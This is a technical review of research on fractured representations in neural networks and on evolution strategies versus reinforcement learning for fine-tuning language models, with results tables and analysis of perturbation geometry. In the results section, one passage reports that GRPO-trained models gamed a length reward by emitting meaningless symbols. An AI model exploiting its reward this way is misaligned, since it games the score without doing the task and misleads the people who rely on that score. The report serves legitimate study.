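The picture networks were trained on every pixel, so there were no new inputs on which a reusable rule could have done better than separate pieces. A language model, by contrast, has to predict text it has never seen, and storing a regularity once may help it do so. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw many different skulls, which might force it to represent their symmetry, but they haven't tried it.

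Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025 an image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed with an ape's hand. Kumar and colleagues take such failures as signs of fractured knowledge. They don't accept success as evidence against it, because the network trained to draw a skull also produces a perfect image despite its fractured interior, so behaviour alone can't settle whether a large model's knowledge is fractured.

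Studies of the insides of large models have had mixed results. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer trained on the board game Othello, which tracked the board using many narrow rules for particular squares. Sheppard and colleagues cite other studies that found smooth, regular structures for colours and days of the week in language models. They suggest that models may organize topics well when they have plenty of training data on them, and rarer topics badly.

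Larger networks may also be better at keeping concepts apart. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, a 2025 study of Google's Gemma 2, found a mechanism for doing this in the version with 27 billion parameters, but only a weak and noisy form of it in the version with 2 billion. If this holds more widely, tiny networks make the problem look worse than it is in large ones.

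*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why prediction might favour separate parts. If the data depend on ten independent factors with three possible states each, representing every combination takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 dimensions, while representing each factor separately takes only 10 × 2 = 20 and loses no information. But these parts are directions in the network's activity, and each may be spread over many units, so they are less cleanly separated than in a network where one weight moves only the apple's stem.

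One way to test for fracture in large models is to disable a fact in one task and see whether it disappears from others. A model that stored each fact only once should lose it in every task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) applies this test to the language model OLMo-2-7B. It trains a separate mask for each fact and task, then measures how much the mask changes the model's answers in other tasks.

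### An experiment that would isolate the optimizer

None of these studies changed only the optimizer. To do that, researchers could train copies of one layered network from the same random starting weights, some with gradient descent and others with evolutionary search, until they all draw the same picture equally well. They would repeat this from many sets of starting weights and have people judge the hidden maps without knowing which method produced them.

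The main obstacle is that evolution with a fixed target usually fails on Picbreeder's pictures, as Earle and colleagues note. Researchers could use simpler pictures, or give both methods the skull's ancestors as a series of targets and add the same units and connections at the same points. The data for the second option exist in the surviving archive, which contains 9,758 published pictures with their complete ancestry. If gradient descent also produced reusable parts under these conditions, the original difference would come from the series of targets and the growth of the network. If only evolution produced them, the optimizer would be responsible.

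Evolution strategies (ES) with small perturbations behave like noisy gradient descent, so they should also produce fractured networks on a fixed target. With larger perturbations, ES favours weights that tolerate random changes, so its pictures might survive changes to single weights even if the network had no reusable parts. The experiment would therefore also have to compare the hidden maps.

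## Evolution strategies on large language models, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 researchers began to compare evolution strategies (ES) with gradient methods on language models with billions of weights, whereas the networks that draw skulls and butterflies have only thousands. Most of these comparisons concern fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a particular task after it has learned from a large amount of text (pretraining).

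### Why rewards suit evolution strategies

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss varies smoothly with these probabilities, so backpropagation can compute exact slopes. Fine-tuning often uses a reward instead. The model writes a whole answer, and a program scores it 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves the text the same, but occasionally it changes one token and with it the rest of the answer. The reward is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, much like Minsky's mesas.

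Reinforcement learning gets around this, as it does in video games, by making choices at random. Here the choices are tokens, whose probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. GRPO, a standard method, samples several answers to the same question and makes every token of the better ones more likely, including tokens that contributed nothing. ES instead perturbs the weights, and each perturbed model writes its most likely answer. Neither method has exact gradients of the reward, so the comparison is fairer than in image classification.

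ES can use any score as a reward, including one that depends on more than one answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), the reward depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to a separate answer about its own knowledge. Ordinary gradient training can't easily use such a reward because it works on individual examples.

### Results against reinforcement learning

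In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of seven language models using only 30 perturbed copies per step. Earlier experiments had sometimes used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the use of so few copies as a break with a long-held assumption.

Their main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table shows accuracy in percent. The third column gives the best result from three reinforcement learning set-ups, one using the older method PPO and two using GRPO.

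| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

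All methods evaluated the same total number of training samples. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model but used the same ES settings throughout, which should have favoured reinforcement learning.

Other groups have not found such a large advantage for ES. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared ES and GRPO on four mathematical tasks with two small models. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO reached 56.4% on Countdown and ES reached 53.0%. Both scores are higher than in the first study, but GRPO's rose much more, so the reinforcement learning results in that study were probably far below what the method can achieve.

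*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. After 300 steps, ES was ahead of GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Together, the three studies suggest that the two methods reach similar accuracy and that which one does better depends on the model and the settings.

Qiu and colleagues also trained models to give short answers, using a reward that measured only how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this by writing a few meaningless symbols, unless the reward included a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Models trained with ES never did this, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to ES favouring robust solutions, since an exploit that depends on precise weights would fail in most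 of the perturbed models. But one task is not enough to show that ES generally prevents models from exploiting their reward.

### Cheaper perturbations and pretraining without gradients

Ordinary ES runs slowly on graphics processors because every copy needs its own full set of changed weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* introduces a method called EGGROLL that avoids this. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, a full perturbation consists of 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL can instead draw two lists of 4,096 numbers, a and b, and add every product of an entry from a with an entry from b. For an input x, a perturbed copy then computes:

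x(W + abᵀ) = xW + (x·a)bᵀ

Every copy uses the same matrix W, so the processor can do the large multiplication for all of them together and add a small correction for each. Each perturbation can change the matrix in only a few independent ways, but the update combines many perturbations, so it can change the matrix in many. With large populations, EGGROLL trains billion-parameter models about 100 times faster than ordinary ES and reaches up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

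This speed made it possible to pretrain a small language model that uses only whole numbers. Rounding creates flat steps with no slope, which seriously hinders backpropagation but not ES. Trained with a population of 1,048,576, the model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by SGD in ordinary precision. The two models differ in architecture as well as training method, so the result doesn't show that ES trains better.

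ES also used at least 20,000 times as much computation per step as backpropagation would have. Each step used 16 pieces of text. Even if each of the million copies of the model read only one of them, a step took over a million runs. Backpropagation takes about as much computation as three runs for each piece of text, or 48 runs for all 16. Small populations did much worse in this experiment.

The difference in compute is much smaller in fine-tuning by reward, because generating answers takes up much of the time in both methods. Abdi and colleagues found that ES and GRPO needed similar numbers of steps on every task except Countdown. ES also uses less memory, since it doesn't store intermediate results for a backward pass. *HYPER-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ES used about a tenth as much GPU memory as gradient-based fine-tuning.

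### Why 30 perturbations can be enough

The cosine formula seems to make the small populations hopeless. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculated that for a model with 7 billion parameters and 30 perturbations, each unit of useful movement comes with about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement. The cosine formula gives the same result:

√(30 / (30 + 7,000,000,000 + 1)) ≈ 0.0000655, or 1 in 15,275

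Both calculations assume an even slope and independent random numbers, so their agreement is not independent evidence. They also describe the best case. If noisy scores halve the useful part, the ratio rises to about 30,000.

But the ratio alone doesn't determine whether a step helps. Irrelevant movement only does harm if the reward falls in those directions. In the analysis by Dailey and colleagues, the average gain from one step is at best about:

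gain = αg − α²S/(2N)

Here α is the step size, g the steepness of the reward, N the number of perturbations and S the sum of the reward's downward curvatures in all directions. The number of parameters matters only through its effect on S, and flat directions add nothing to S.

Suppose a model has a billion parameters, but the reward curves downward in only 100 directions, each with a curvature of 1. Then S = 100. With g = 1 and α = 0.1, the gain is:

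| Perturbations | Gain per step |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.067 |
| 30 | 0.083 |
| 300 | 0.098 |
| 3,000 | 0.100 |

Beyond 30 perturbations, using a hundred times as many increases the gain by only a fifth. If all billion directions had a curvature of 1, the cosine would be the same, but a step would need more than 50 million perturbations to improve the reward at all.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning resembles the first case. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of combinations of a pretrained model's parameters can work about as well as adjusting all of them. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a more recent study in which updating 13 parameters was enough to learn mathematical reasoning tasks. Hoy and colleagues report a finding by Liang and others that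 the fine-tuning landscape curves noticeably in only a few directions.

Dailey and colleagues tested their analysis while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model to solve small Sudoku puzzles. As they increased the population, the gain per step levelled off at about 30 perturbations, although the update kept getting shorter. This would be expected if extra perturbations mostly remove harmless movement.

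### Better models from worse offspring

In the same experiments, Dailey and colleagues noticed that all 30 perturbed models did worse than their parent for most of training, yet the parent kept improving. Selecting the best perturbed model as the next parent would have made the parent worse.

The lengths of the movements explain this. With the settings used, the final update was about 11 times shorter than each perturbation. The harm from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it was about 120 times smaller for the update. The perturbations were nearly all the same length and lost similar amounts of reward through curvature, so the differences between their scores still showed which directions were better.

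When the perturbations were ten times smaller, some offspring scored higher than the parent, but training made less progress. At that scale, the scores depended mainly on which answers happened to flip between right and wrong. Moving a short distance in the direction of the best of the 30 large perturbations also worked, but less well than averaging all of them.

### Whether ES is ineffective at this scale

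Gu and colleagues concluded more pessimistically, from much the same geometry, that direct ES on billions of parameters is ineffective and unstable. They proved that as the number of parameters grows, even the best of a limited number of random directions becomes almost perpendicular to the gradient. The movements perpendicular to the gradient then accumulate into a random walk away from the pretrained model.

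Gu and colleagues' method first takes a few GRPO steps on each of several groups of examples. Each short run gives one direction of change, and an evolutionary method then searches for the best way to combine these directions. For the smallest model, this reduced the search to 960 numbers. The method averaged 57.1% on four arithmetic tests, compared with 56.2% for GRPO alone. When random directions replaced the GRPO ones, the average fell to 47.6%. A small search space is therefore not enough unless it contains useful directions.

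The proofs are consistent with the cosine formula, but they don't establish that direct ES fails, because they don't show how much harm the irrelevant movement does. In the main tables, Gu and colleagues compared their method with evolution of LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices, not with ES on all the weights. In experiments that did use all the weights, ES could match or come close to GRPO. The objection about the random walk is stronger, since the drift does have side effects.

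### When rewards tie

A right-or-wrong reward can also leave ES with no information. Suppose ES tests each perturbation by adding it to one copy of the model and subtracting it from another. If both copies get the same number of questions right, the pair says nothing about which way to move. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, estimate the probability of a tie as:

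q ≈ 1 / √(4πB·p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

B is the number of questions, p is the model's accuracy, and ρ measures how strongly the two copies tend to get the same questions right. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 16 questions, p = 0.466 and ρ = 0.424, the formula gives a tie probability of 0.186, and the measured share of ties was 0.190. With two pairs, the probability that both tie is 0.19², or about 4%, so ties alone shouldn't prevent training.

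Training with two pairs nevertheless failed under the usual procedure, which subtracts the average score difference and divides by the standard deviation. With only two pairs, this always gives +1 and −1 (or a fixed multiple of them), whether the original differences were 0.06 and 0 or 0.6 and 0, so a lucky answer moves the model as far as a large improvement does. When Cho and Han left out this normalization, training no longer collapsed. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved on both tasks, while the one with 0.5 billion improved only on the easier task.

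Thirty perturbations are therefore not a fixed minimum. The gain formula suggests that small populations can work if the steps are also small, because halving the step size halves the useful part of the gain but quarters the harm from curvature. Malladi and others had already fine-tuned language models in 2023 with a smooth reward, using a single pair of perturbations per step.

### Similar accuracy, different weights

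Hoy and colleagues measured how far ES and GRPO move a model. If ES mostly takes a random walk, the squared distance after T steps should be about α²Td/N, where d is the number of parameters. With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion parameters), this predicts a distance of 86.6 after 100 steps and 173.2 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the same model by only 1.0 and 1.8 over the same sequence of tasks.

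GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES left only 2% to 4% almost unchanged. The two methods changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine of roughly 0.0001 between them.

Yet Hoy and colleagues found no barrier on the straight line between an ES solution and a GRPO solution. Accuracy at the points in between was close to that of the two ends, or higher. Separately trained networks usually have a barrier between them, which may be missing here because both solutions started from the same pretrained model. The random-walk account also predicts no barrier, because nearly all of the difference between the solutions lies in directions that hardly affect the task.

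But these directions can affect other abilities. Abdi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text. ES had almost finished learning Countdown after about 200 steps, but accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling as training continued and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, it stayed stable. By step 500, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

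Hoy and colleagues found a milder effect after training on four tasks in succession. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But on a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. They trained GRPO without a penalty for changing the model's behaviour, so such a penalty can't explain why GRPO preserved general knowledge better.

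For the same distance moved, the GRPO direction harmed general abilities more than the ES direction. ES causes more forgetting overall because it moves the weights much farther, eventually out of the region where random changes are harmless. Stopping early reduces the forgetting. Using four times as many perturbations should also halve the random drift, but it takes four times as much computation per step.

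### Random guesses near pretrained weights

Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, leaves out the repeated steps. It makes up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, each with randomly perturbed weights, tests them on a small set of examples and keeps the best 50. These 50 models answer each new question by majority vote. RandOpt is close to Guess and Check, except that its guesses lie near pretrained weights.

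Gan and Isola first measured how often a single perturbation improved accuracy by a given amount. The share that did so rose steadily with model size across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the successful perturbations were specialists that improved some tasks and made others worse. They call a neighbourhood of such specialists a thicket of task experts.

With 50 voters, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES for the same training computation. It failed on a 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 and helped the smallest Qwen model only slightly. On models without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size.

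This is consistent with the finding that all the offspring in an ES run can be worse than their parent. Dailey and colleagues also saw many offspring beat the original pretrained model. The share of offspring that beat their parent dropped to zero only partway through fine-tuning, once the parent had become good at the task.

A smaller experiment suggests that the thickets come from varied training data, which may leave many behaviours within a short distance of the final weights. Gan and Isola varied the pretraining of a network that continues curves, then perturbed its weights and tested it on a straight line. Without pretraining, the perturbations hardly changed the shape of its predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, such as waves, straight lines and steps, the perturbed networks produced many different continuations, some of them close to the right line. A network pretrained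 only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so perturbing it didn't help.

Some of the gains came from corrected formatting. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RandOpt raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model to 86.7%. Of this total, 19.0 points came from questions where the original model had found the right number but presented it wrongly, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

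### The reply: varied answers and voting

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced large gains of this kind without changing any weights, and explained them differently. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. To make each version of the model, Dufour and colleagues added a fixed random number to each score, so that the version slightly preferred some tokens to others. They then selected the best 50 versions and let them vote, as in RandOpt.

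They also tried voting without selection, using answers sampled at random from the original model. The table shows accuracy in percent for OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Task | Original model | Perturbed weights | Perturbed scores | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
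| Programming (MBPP) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| Chemistry (USPTO) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

Perturbing the scores worked about as well as perturbing the weights, even though it used 1,000 random versions instead of 5,000. When both methods used 5,000, their results were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method was better in three combinations.

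Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from varied answers, selection and voting. For a strong model, voting alone produces most of the gain. Selection matters more for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers are often wrong. On Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, voting alone reached at most 34.3%, while selected weight perturbations reached 37.4%.

This weakens the evidence for experts hidden in the weights, but Dufour and colleagues accept that the weights may still contain useful structure. They tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola measured perturbations that improved models of up to 32 billion. Gan and Isola had already found that RandOpt worked much less well when it kept only the best model, and that PPO, GRPO and ES also improved with voting across models.

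Voting can't explain the success of ES in the earlier comparisons, because ES produces a single model. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, that model answered 78.6% of Countdown questions correctly, up from 20.5%. Part of this gain could come from better formatting or a general preference for certain tokens. Running ES on the output scores alone would show how much ES can achieve without changing the weights.

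### What pretraining contributes

ES can train a network from random weights if the task is simple enough. Dailey and colleagues trained an image network with 60,000 parameters on MNIST using a population of only 16 perturbations per step. But for language models, small populations have worked only after pretraining, and the attempt to pretrain a small model with ES depended on very large populations. Success in fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that evolution could have found the pretrained weights with a reasonable amount of compute.

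Gan and Isola compare their finding to the Baldwin effect, although in their case gradient descent supplies the starting point instead of evolution. Backpropagation needs much less compute than ES when every token provides an exact gradient, but ES becomes competitive when only a score for the whole answer is available.

It is less clear whether the pretraining has to use gradients, because the experiments compare pretrained models with untrained ones, and all the large pretrained models learned by gradient descent. A model pretrained to the same loss with ES might have as many improvements near its weights, or more, since ES favours weights that tolerate random changes. Researchers could test this by pretraining two small models with the same architecture and data, one with gradient descent and the other with ES.

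Random search near pretrained weights may also only improve abilities the model almost has already. In Gan and Isola's experiments, the gains levelled off as they drew more perturbations and used larger models. They suggest that further improvement may require moving farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be too rare to find by guessing.
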